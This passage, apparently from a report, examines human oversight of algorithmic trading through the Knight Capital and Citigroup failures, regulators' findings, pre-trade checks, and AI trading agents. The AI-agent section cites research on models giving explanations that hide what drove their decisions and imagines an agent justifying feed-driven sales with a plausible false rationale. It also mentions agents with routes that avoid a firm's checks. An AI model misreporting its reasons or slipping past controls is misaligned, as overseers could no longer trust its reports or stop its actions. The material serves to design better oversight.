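| Stop | Nothing linked the firm's limits to the router, so it went on sending orders while engineers searched for the fault. |

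The SEC did not time each stage, but senior staff noticed the positions at the open, so detection can't have taken much of the 45 minutes. Staff seem to have spent most of that time diagnosing the problem, and to have left the router connected because nobody had clear instructions to disconnect it.

In one attempted repair, engineers made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, and without the new code, incoming orders activated it there too. Removing the code was a reasonable guess, since the newest change often causes a new fault.

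Knight's $460 million loss divided by 45 minutes is about $10 million a minute. This overstates ℓ because it includes losses from unwinding the positions, which the SEC does not report separately. The growth of the positions is a better guide. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, or about $148 million a minute, and lost about 7 cents on each dollar of them. At these average rates, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the positions to about $740 million and the loss to about $51 million.

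The real figure would probably have been lower, because the failed repair presumably sped up the trading later on and small positions are cheaper to unwind than large ones. Knight had also been buying at prices that its own orders had pushed up. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

An alert within five seconds, as the later European rule requires, would have come when the unwanted positions were about $12 million, early enough to be useful if someone was allowed to act on it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions appeared, and at the average rate the router would have passed it in about one second. The limit had no effect because it relied on a person who knew the number and was watching a delayed screen. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had strategies that shut down automatically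 when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

### Stopping before the cause is known

Knight's engineers tried to find the fault first and stop it second. Reversing the order removes diagnosis from the bill, at the price of some needless stops. Stopping first pays when

$$p \times \ell \times t_{\text{diagnose}} > K$$

where p is the chance that the fault is real and K is the cost of stopping a healthy algorithm. Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being real, the fault would lose £20,000 a minute and diagnosis takes ten minutes. Stopping at once saves £20,000 on average. If a needless stop costs £5,000 in missed trades, the trader should press the button, even though nine times out of ten nothing will be wrong.

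K can be much higher for a firm with half-finished hedges, as in the futures example, or for one that has promised an exchange to quote prices all day. A single rule for every algorithm would therefore be a mistake. But it makes sense to let one person stop an algorithm and require two to restart it, because a mistaken restart can be as expensive as the original fault.

The review after an incident is a firm's last chance to learn from it, and Knight had already missed one such chance. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight had not considered whether its controls would catch erroneous orders from other systems. If Knight had examined why nothing stopped the bad quotes, as well as why the desk sent them, someone might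 have looked at the router.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, less than 3% of what the fault cost. It was the SEC's first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

### What supervisors have found since

By 2025 the FCA found that firms' controls had improved. All ten firms in its review had adequate automatic checks on orders before they reached the market. Most had complete lists of their algorithms and formal procedures for releasing them, and their self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018.

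The weaknesses were mostly about people. In some firms, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. Some lists did not say who was approved to operate each algorithm, and some firms had not clearly assigned responsibility for their trading controls. These gaps can leave staff unsure who may stop an algorithm when something goes wrong. At some firms, a few employees also had to work through a very large number of market-abuse alerts, much like the fraud reviewers who face thousands of false alarms.

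The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, disclosed that the regulator had used attestations with two of the firms to make sure they made progress. An attestation is a formal statement from a firm, usually signed by a senior person, that it has met or will meet a requirement.

The review relied on firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. It published no response times, so it doesn't show whether a typical firm would need thirty seconds or thirty minutes to stop a faulty algorithm. The sample was also small, with ten firms, and included no large banks.

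More recent findings cover banks and are less comforting. In *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, Jakubowski (2026) reported in November that the FCA had found failures at wholesale banks, which serve companies and investors, and that these had led to undetected monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions. The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) lists algorithmic trading controls among the areas in that month's update on resilience. Knight also had unintended positions, although nothing suggests that the banks' positions were close to the same size.

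Software from outside suppliers is another weak point. A firm that rents an algorithm may have to phone the supplier to find out what the algorithm is doing, which slows diagnosis. *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives*, from the law firm CMS, says that firms in wholesale markets reported 170 operational incidents to the FCA in 2025, and that third parties were the root cause of 26% of them. These figures cover operational incidents of all kinds, not just trading faults.

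In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, addressed this in a briefing for national supervisors, which it describes as non-binding (ESMA, 2026). According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The briefing also restates that systems must withstand twice the message or trade volume of the previous six months. This matters because Knight's monitoring screen gave inaccurate reports when volume surged.

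### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a task can make the remaining human work harder. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, but the argument applies fairly directly to a trading desk.

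One problem is that people watching for rare events become less attentive over time. In the 1940s, to study why radar operators missed faint signals, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and respond when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The task was easy and the volunteers knew exactly what to look for, whereas a trader watching for a fault doesn't know what it will look like or whether it will happen this year.

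Trust in an automated system also makes people worse at supervising it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people do several flight-simulator tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. Those whose system was consistently reliable noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. People monitored well when it was their only task. A trader who must also answer clients and watch four other algorithms is closer to the people doing several tasks.

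Alerts are the usual remedy for poor attention, since automated monitoring doesn't depend on a person staying alert. Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working. The FCA found this problem at banks, where gaps in monitoring had gone undetected. A screen with no alerts looks the same whether the algorithm is working properly or the feed has failed, so a firm should occasionally trigger test alerts to check that they arrive and that somebody responds.

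Bainbridge also argues that people who mostly watch a machine lose the skill to correct it, and Mitchell and colleagues give the same warning about AI agents. These people also lack a current picture of the situation when they have to take over. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a sense of what the process was doing. On a trading desk, catching up for that long could take most of the time in which Knight lost $460 million. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

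These studies don't fit trading perfectly. Trading screens are rarely dull, traders have money at stake, and Knight's senior staff did spot the problem at the open. Knight is better evidence for the point about taking over, because capable people who had not needed to understand the system for years made a sensible guess that was wrong.

The obvious remedy is practice. A firm could replay a bad day on a test system, insert a fault without warning the desk, and time how long staff take to detect the fault, diagnose it, decide what to do and stop the system. This would give the firm measured times to use in the formula, which few firms can otherwise get without a real disaster. Drills can rehearse only the faults that someone has thought of, so they are better for teaching staff when to stop a system than how to work out what is wrong with it.

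### When the system is an AI agent

An AI agent that sets the price or size of an order would generally fall under the existing EU rules on algorithmic trading. CMS explains that ESMA's definition of algorithmic trading includes cases where a person intervenes before the order goes out, as long as the algorithm determines part of the order. The EU AI Act does not currently class trading as high-risk, so its human oversight requirement for high-risk systems does not apply. Supervision of trading agents in the EU therefore depends mostly on rules written for ordinary algorithms.

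Those rules rely heavily on testing, which is less informative for an agent than for a rule-based algorithm. If developers give a rule-based algorithm the same prices and starting position twice, it will normally do the same thing both times. An agent built on a language model may not, because the model usually picks each word partly at random, and a small difference early on can lead to a different plan. One good run in a simulated crash therefore shows only that the agent can behave well in those conditions.

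Repeating the test helps, but slowly. If an agent makes a serious mistake with probability q in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

$$(1-q)^n$$

An agent with a 3% error rate has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test runs without an error. So after 100 clean runs, a firm can be reasonably confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 decisions a day could still make six serious mistakes daily. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and either bound holds only if the tests resemble live trading.

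The agent may also change after the tests, as the FS-Reasoning Agent does. Aldridge and colleagues describe another such design, FinMem, which stores market events in layers of memory by importance and retrieves some of them before each decision. They report that this makes its trading more stable and easier to interpret over time. According to CMS's summary of ESMA's briefing, a firm must retest an algorithm after any modification that may alter its behaviour. It is unclear whether a new memory counts as a modification. Retesting after every new memory would be impossible, so a sensible firm would probably retest on a schedule and whenever the agent's trading moved outside a set range.

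Diagnosis also changes, because a trader can ask an agent, unlike a rule-based program, why it sold. The agent will answer fluently in seconds, but its answer may not describe what drove the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in questions and examined the cases where models used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

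Those models are now old, and they were answering test questions rather than trading, but the risk for a supervisor is still clear. Suppose an agent sells bank shares because of a corrupted price feed, but explains that it is reducing exposure ahead of an interest-rate decision. The explanation sounds prudent, so the trader lets it continue. Knight's staff, by contrast, knew that they had not identified the problem. A safer practice is to use the agent's explanation as a starting point and check it against records that the agent does not write, such as the data it received, the tools it used and the orders it sent. ESMA's briefing says that algorithms should be explainable, and CMS notes that many AI tools may not be.

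The kill switch also needs some redesign. An ordinary algorithm usually has one route to the market, but an agent may have access to several brokers or may have passed part of the job to another agent. Telling the agent to stop relies on the faulty system to carry out the instruction. The FCA found that many firms run their automatic checks on an internal server that every order must pass through. Blocking orders there works whatever the agent has decided. The firm should also withdraw the agent's passwords and account access, in case it has a route that avoids the server.

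Before a restart, staff have to decide which parts of the agent's memory to keep. If the corrupted feed led it to conclude that banks were collapsing, that conclusion will stay in its memory after the feed is repaired. The firm would need a copy of the agent saved before the fault, and some confidence about when the fault began.

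## The two forms of supervision compared at market speed

If the person overseeing the system is slow or absent, its actions are delayed under human approval but go ahead under live supervision, leaving the firm with the consequences. Which arrangement works depends on how much time the person has, how many decisions arrive, and whether the person can understand them and has the information and authority to act.

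### Market time and human time

Neither form of supervision can work in the fastest part of the market. Suppose news raises the value of a supermarket share from £5.00 to £5.01 while an offer to sell at £5.00 is still in the order book. The seller tries to cancel it, and fast traders race to buy the shares first.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, timed these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data omit the losers' orders because failed orders never change the order book. The researchers therefore obtained every message between traders and the exchange, including failed orders, for the roughly 350 shares in the FTSE 350 index over nine weeks in autumn 2015.

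The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The median gap was 46 microseconds and the mean was 79. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Those races lasted 0.043 seconds in total, and about 22% of FTSE 100 trading volume took place in races.

The fastest hardware is now much quicker than that. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites a record of 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) between the last bit of market data that a decision needs and the first bit of the resulting order.

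People are several orders of magnitude slower. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier work that found a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate. In many activities, people need at least about a second to notice a cue and physically react, which is long enough for more than 20,000 races of median length.

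Deciding also takes longer than reacting. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 to 39 seconds to judge one request from an agent, depending on the screen. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people working alongside a web-browsing agent averaged 14 to 24 seconds intervening. Neither experiment involved trading, but 15 to 40 seconds is a reasonable guess for a simple approval by someone already at the screen.

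### What causes ultrafast price spikes

Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps and falls. They counted a jump or fall if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, more than ten per trading day.

They also found that the pattern of spike sizes changed at durations below about a second, and concluded that machines alone set prices at those speeds. In their model, very fast programs have to be simple, so they have few strategies and many end up using the same one by accident. Their combined orders then move the price sharply. The evidence is indirect because the data did not identify who traded.

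Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame market rules instead. US rules protect the best displayed price on each exchange but not the offers behind it. A trader can use an intermarket sweep order to take the best price on every exchange and send the rest of a large order to just one. The remainder then trades at progressively worse prices on that exchange, even if others have better prices further down their order books. In October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. Of the 58 trades in that fall, 57 were sweep orders. Golub and colleagues studied 5,140 spikes in four volatile months and attributed 68% to sweep orders.

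Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found more evidence for large orders. In roughly 60% of the 5,529 spikes they identified in 2007 and 2008, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%. Their timestamps were accurate only to the second, a serious weakness in a study of such short events.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, used finer timestamps and counted 526 spikes in 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 spikes, 492 came on one day, when short sellers rushed to buy shares back. The gap between the best bid and the best offer tended to widen before a spike, and the biggest jumps tended to involve little trading. Henrichs and colleagues think cancelled orders probably leave holes in the order book, so that even a modest order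 can move the price a long way. Any trader, human or machine, could cause this.

Fast traders may still make spikes worse. In *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025) found no evidence that these firms trigger the shocks, but found that they add to the pressure once a shock has begun. FCA researchers found in UK data from 2014 and 2015 that the firms driving such moves were mostly hybrids, which trade mainly for clients but may use similar technology.

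On balance, the evidence suggests that thin order books and large orders usually trigger the spikes, rather than many interacting machines. This matters for oversight because a firm can compare a large order with the available bids before sending it. If hundreds of small orders cause the spike together, there is no single order to refuse. Either way, a supervisor who sees the spike on a screen is too late to prevent it. Some of the damage lasts, as Braun and colleagues found that about 30% of spikes had recovered less than a fifth of the move dozens of trades later.

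### Whether AI agents outrun people

Language models are much slower than the programs that win these races. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested small models in a simulated market that gave better prices to faster traders. A model with 14 billion parameters (a measure of its size) took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision, depending on how much they compressed it. Even 0.71 seconds is about 15,000 times the median gap in the London races.

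Speed helped only while the decisions remained good. The larger model gained 17.2% in a day when it took 1.30 seconds per decision and 26.5% when it took 0.71 seconds. With heavier compression, it took under 0.6 seconds and earned nothing. A smaller model took about 0.4 seconds and lost money. The simulation replayed one day's prices for two shares, so the returns are weak evidence about real trading. The response times are more useful, although newer chips and models will change them.

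Agents that do research before trading take far longer. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a system in which four analyst agents, a portfolio manager agent and a risk manager agent work through a morning session. The system could buy shares only during this session, which took a median of ten minutes. In *LiveMACE* (2026), a test with live prices and pretend money, agents begin a round of decisions every four hours.

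Some AI agents, but not all, are therefore too fast for a person to review every decision. If a small model decides in under a second, prices would go stale during each review. But a 33-second review, the median with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, would add only about 5% to a ten-minute session, so time alone is a poor reason to drop approval for an agent that works at that pace.

| Time available | What happens in it | Can a person approve each action? | Can a person step in while it runs? |
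|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 80 microseconds | A typical race in Aquilina and colleagues' data | No | No |
| Under 1.5 seconds | A price spike of the kind Johnson and colleagues counted | Only a large order that might start it | No, though they can stop later orders |
| 0.4 to 1.3 seconds | One decision by a small model in Kang and colleagues' test | Only if the order can wait much longer than the model took | They can stop a run of bad decisions, but not the first |
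| 15 to 40 seconds | A person reads and judges a simple request | Yes, if there are few requests | Yes, if the alert is clear and the response rehearsed |
| 10 minutes | A morning session in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* | Yes | Yes |
| 4 hours | The interval between decision rounds in *LiveMACE* | Yes | Yes |
| Days | A change to a fund's strategy or limits | Yes, and a committee can discuss it | Yes, by reviewing results each day |

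When a slow agent hands a sale to an ordinary trading algorithm, a person has time to approve the plan, but the algorithm's individual orders may still go out too fast for anyone to check.

### Number and comprehension

Once there is enough time for one decision, the next limit is how many arrive. If n agents each produce a decision every T seconds and a review takes r seconds, the number of reviewers needed at any moment is

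$$\text{reviewers} = \frac{n \times r}{T}$$

If each review takes 33 seconds, one person working without breaks could just keep up with 18 agents that each make a decision every ten minutes. A single agent making a decision every 0.71 seconds would need about 46 reviewers.

A whole market produces far too many messages for people to check one by one. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* reports 2.2 billion messages in its London sample over 43 trading days, or roughly 1,700 a second. Even if only half were instructions from traders, reading each for five seconds would take more than 4,000 people working at once.

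Retail brokers may face a similar problem with slower agents. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). If each account placed one order a day and the broker spent 33 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 1,375 hours a day. Customers could approve their own orders instead, but then nobody would see that thousands of them were approving the same trade.

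Decisions are also harder to understand when many steps lead to them. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) studies trading agents that delegate research to other agents, and its records contain more than 35,000 model turns by the research agents alone. A person could approve the final orders without reading any of those turns, but a mistake in the research could make a bad order look sensible.

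Approval and supervision give people different chances to notice such a mistake. An approver sees each order closely and may spot a wrong price, while a supervisor sees less of each order but can notice that the agent has sold bank shares every morning for a week. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between continuous control, as in a self-driving car, and separate cases, as in fraud detection. Trading has features of both, because each order is a separate case but the fund's positions change all day.

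Approvers get tired and supervisors lose focus. Hallsworth points out in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that the same person may face both problems on the same day, and that the remedies are almost opposite. Giving a supervisor with little to do a queue of approvals might keep them alert, but it would also distract them from the running system.

### Information and power to act

An approver can block an order by doing nothing, but this can be harmful if the order would have reduced a risk. For example, a fund that needs to sell futures to protect its shares is exposed until somebody approves the sale.

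A supervisor has to interrupt something already happening, which takes authority and working tools. A Wolters Kluwer survey that Wang and Saxena cite found that 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. A kill switch that only pauses an agent may also leave its earlier orders open. When *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* paused its agents on 11 October 2026, 133 orders remained open in 46 accounts.

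Firms can test whether either arrangement gives a person real control. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest if the approver agrees to everything. It recommends planting errors, as in a reliance drill, and measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. For supervision, it recommends measuring the time to first acknowledgement and the time to competent control, and recording what the agent does in between. The time to competent control matters more, because a supervisor can click "acknowledge" in two seconds without knowing what is wrong.

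### Setting the limits beforehand

*Illusion of Control*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that firms should largely stop relying on people to intervene during fast trading. Markets have already outpaced human attention and reaction times, and the paper cites Knight Capital and the 2010 flash crash as cases where intervention failed. It proposes building the controls into the system. Circuit breakers would adjust to market conditions, people would approve constraints on a model before it runs, and agents would monitor themselves and refer only ambiguous cases to a person.

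Some regulators are moving in a similar direction. Breeden doubts that a person can approve every agent action. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that Bank of England and Financial Stability Board executives consider human checks on individual outputs inadequate and want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act's oversight duties poorly suit systems meant to run largely without people.

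Some experimental evidence supports limits that work without a person. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which 400 agents sold their whole positions after a fake headline and crashed the price. An automatic order freeze that did not wait for a language model prevented the crash, as did hard loss limits outside the model. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. The investing system with the ten-minute sessions has a 3% daily loss limit that runs without a language model, but the check runs only every 30 minutes, so losses could pass 3% between checks.

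The main objection is that people can write constraints only for failures they foresee. The supermarket sale, for example, passed every check on the order and still broke the fund's industry limit. Automatic controls can also fail unnoticed, as the counter in Knight's Power Peg did.

Limits on outcomes partly answer this objection. A cap on losses or total positions works whatever the cause, so nobody has to predict that a technician will miss a server. But a limit works only if the harm shows up in the number it measures. The fund with too much in banks has not lost money yet, so a loss limit would allow the sale.

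Referring only ambiguous cases to people raises another difficulty, because the system has to recognise which cases those are. If it refers a share e of the harmful decisions and reviewers catch a share c of those, the overall catch rate is

$$e \times c$$

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day, four of them harmful. Reviewing them all at 33 seconds each would take more than 18 hours. If overloaded reviewers caught only 13.6% of the harmful decisions, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, they would stop about one every two days. If the agent referred just 20 decisions, reviewing them would take 11 minutes, and reviewers might catch 80% of any harmful ones. Referral would then stop more harmful decisions as long as those 20 included more than 17% of them.

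That standard is low, and a reasonably good filter should meet it. But the filter will tend to miss cases where the agent is confident and wrong. An agent that trusts a corrupted price feed, for example, has no reason to call its decision ambiguous. A firm should therefore also have reviewers check some of the decisions that the agent did not refer, with some chosen at random and others by a separate program. *Illusion of Control* makes a strong case against relying on people to interrupt trades in microseconds, but a weaker one for letting agents decide when they need supervision.

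### Slowing the market

Exchanges could also slow the market itself, for example with a speed bump, a short delay added to some or all orders. If the exchange delays attempts to buy but not cancellations, the supermarket seller gets time to withdraw the outdated £5.00 offer. Delaying every message equally would not help the seller, because the messages would still arrive in the same order.

Another method is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and matches them together at a single price instead of handling them one at a time. A trader who arrives 10 microseconds before a rival gains nothing if both orders go into the same auction, so traders have to compete by offering a better price. That should push the supermarket shares towards £5.01 and leave the gain with the seller.

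Aquilina and colleagues estimate that designs that eliminate these races would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. They divide the profits from races, about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races, by the average effective spread, their measure of trading cost, which is a little over 3 basis points. On a £10,000 trade, the saving would be roughly 50 pence.

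This is an estimate from 2015 data, not a measured result of introducing speed bumps or auctions. It assumes that traders who post offers would pass on the savings, and other behaviour could change too. Aquilina and colleagues also note that regulators have investigated high-speed trading many times without broadly agreeing on what to do.

The estimate concerns trading costs, so it doesn't show that either design would prevent price spikes or improve human oversight. A tenth of a second is a long time for a trading algorithm but far too short for a person to review an order. To give people time to approve orders, an exchange would need to hold auctions at least 30 or 40 seconds apart, and investors would have to carry unwanted risks while they waited. Many exchanges already impose such a wait at the start and end of the day, when they hold auctions lasting several minutes.

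## Automatic checks on orders before they reach the market

A trading firm can't have a person check every order, but it can have a program do so. A pre-trade control is an automatic check that an order must pass before it reaches the market. A hard block stops the order, while a soft alert warns a person, who may override it. Most of these checks compare the order with a number that someone chose in advance.

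### One faulty order

Suppose the hypothetical fund's system is selling the fund's entire £2 million holding of supermarket shares but enters 2,000,000 as the number of shares. At about £5 each, the order is worth roughly £10 million, five times what the fund owns. The order's minimum price is £4.98 a share, and the last trade was at £5.00.

In the table, q is the number of shares, p is the order's price, p<sub>0</sub> is the price of the last trade and E is the value of the fund's other unsettled trades. The limits are invented.

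| Check | The order passes if | The faulty order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The system may trade this share | It may | Pass |
| Holding | q ≤ shares owned | 2,000,000 against 400,000 | Block |
| Maximum size | q ≤ 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Block |
| Maximum value | q × p ≤ £3 million | £9.96 million | Block |
| Price collar | 0.97p<sub>0</sub> ≤ p ≤ 1.03p<sub>0</sub> | £4.98, between £4.85 and £5.15 | Pass |
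| Duplicates | Identical orders in one second ≤ 3 | 1 | Pass |
| Message rate | Messages in one second ≤ 50 | 1 | Pass |
| Credit or capital | E + q × p ≤ £5 million | £0 + £9.96 million | Block |

In practice the first block would stop the order, so the later rows show what each check would have done alone. The four checks that catch the mistake all concern the amount. The price collar would catch a mistyped price, such as £0.50 instead of £5.00, and the duplicate and message-rate checks are for programs stuck in a loop.

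If the fund had switched off all its own checks, the order would go to its broker, which might reject it for exceeding a £6 million cap on this client's orders. The exchange runs the last checks. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to run price collars and to cap the value and volume of each order. Wiener Börse's *Pre trade controls* describes how the Vienna exchange applies such checks to every order before it enters the order book.

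An exchange has to set its limits for all its members, including the largest. If it accepts single orders of up to £20 million, the fund's £10 million mistake will pass. The exchange also doesn't know what the fund owns or meant to do. ESMA's briefing therefore tells firms not to rely solely on the exchange's checks.

### Why brokers must control the checks

Before 2011, some US brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity without passing through the broker's systems. This was called "naked" access when nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. Customers liked it because it could be faster and cheaper. But the broker was legally responsible for trades it might not know about, and some brokers took the customer's word that suitable checks were in place, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*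 (2010).

That document introduced Rule 15c3-5, which ended naked access. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit;
- orders outside suitable price or size limits, judged one at a time or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

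The broker must also restrict access to approved people and accounts, and make sure that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may let a customer that is also a registered broker run certain regulatory checks, if the customer is better placed to do so. The first broker remains responsible for the overall system and can't delegate the financial limits. Every year it must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

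The broker's exclusive control over the checks matters because a customer competing on speed has a reason to want fewer of them, while the broker may have to cover the losses. Without a common rule, a careful broker could also lose business to a less careful one. The checks do put some traders at a disadvantage, since a delay of even a few microseconds can decide a race to trade.

The rule was already in force in 2012, when Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed to stop its router from sending orders. Even when a rule makes a broker responsible for its checks, someone still has to test that breaching a limit stops an order.

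The EU's rules are more prescriptive. Article 15 of RTS 6 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to use price collars, caps on order value and volume, and message limits. Firms must also set market and credit limits and block traders from instruments they have no permission to trade.

Article 15 also requires an execution throttle, which disables the system after a preset number of repeated executions until a designated employee switches it back on. The throttle resembles Knight's Power Peg counter, but it counts how often a strategy has run, while Power Peg's counter tracked how much of one customer's order was complete.

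A firm may still release a blocked order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader cannot override the block alone.

A firm that gives clients direct electronic access must run its own checks on their orders, separate from any the clients run. ESMA's briefing, which the Dutch markets regulator AFM has republished, says only the firm may set or change the limits used in these checks, even if it buys the software from someone else.

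### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had most of these checks and still sent $189 billion of mistaken orders to a trading algorithm. A person made the mistake, and the algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. The main sources are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

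On the morning of a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The order was for a basket (a group of shares traded together) of the shares in a European index. The screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created 349 orders worth $444 billion.

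The trader did check the size, but used a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value still able to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
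| The trader creates the basket | – | – | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn | $196bn |
| Pop-up with 711 warnings | 0 | $0 | $196bn |
| Final confirmation box | 0 | $0 | $196bn |
| Entry to the trading system | 7 | $7bn | $189bn |
| Suspensions during trading | 242 | $163bn | $24.6bn |

The hard blocks stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The seven orders stopped on entry were more a matter of luck, because they failed due to missing data and markets closed for the holiday. Once trading began, other automatic controls suspended most of the remaining orders when they detected problems such as too many messages or a large price move. Together, the hard blocks and suspensions stopped $411 billion of the $444 billion in orders, although some of the suspended orders had already been partly filled.

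The warnings to the trader did not stop any orders. Of the 711 lines in the pop-up, 65 reported hard blocks and 646 were soft alerts. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and one button overrode all the soft alerts at once. The most useful alert should have reported that the basket was worth more than $100 million. It was at the bottom and showed only that the value could not be found because market data was missing.

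The trader also clicked "OK" on the next box, which showed the correct total of about $196 billion, so bad design doesn't explain everything. Habit may have played a part. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said that traders often saw the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors had also reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of soft alerts in this system were appropriate.

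The trading algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the day, which gave people time to notice. In just under 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had received. The trading system raised 284 alerts about large orders, but they went to a desk that was covering for absent colleagues, and nobody there escalated them. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team did not email the covering desk until 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

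The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07, when a risk screen showed a rapidly growing bet against European shares instead of the expected $1.075 billion position in the other direction. Cancelling the orders took several attempts, and they stopped at 09:10:30. A main European index fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a combined £61.6 million.

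The FCA found that either of two hard blocks would have stopped the entire basket. The first was a cap on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. The second was a block on any order above 95% of a share's average daily trading volume. The London system had this block, but applied it only to orders that took a different route to the market. Citigroup added both controls within two weeks.

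A better soft alert might have worked too. ESMA's briefing recommends that overriding one should take active input, such as entering the order's details again. If the system had asked for the basket's value in dollars, the trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the system could have compared the two figures:

$$\frac{|V_{\text{typed}} - V_{\text{order}}|}{V_{\text{typed}}} \le 5\%$$

The order fails the check because its value, $444 billion, is more than 7,000 times the intended $58 million. The check uses the trader's knowledge of what the order was meant to do, which isn't otherwise available to the computer, and doesn't require the trader to spot the mistake.

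### How tight to set a limit

Citigroup's $2 billion limit on each order was far too loose. The 284 orders that reached the algorithm totaled $189 billion, an average of about $670 million each. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million. Since none of the 284 orders was above $2 billion, at least 68 must have been above $250 million to reach that total, so the lower limit would have stopped at least another $135 billion in orders.

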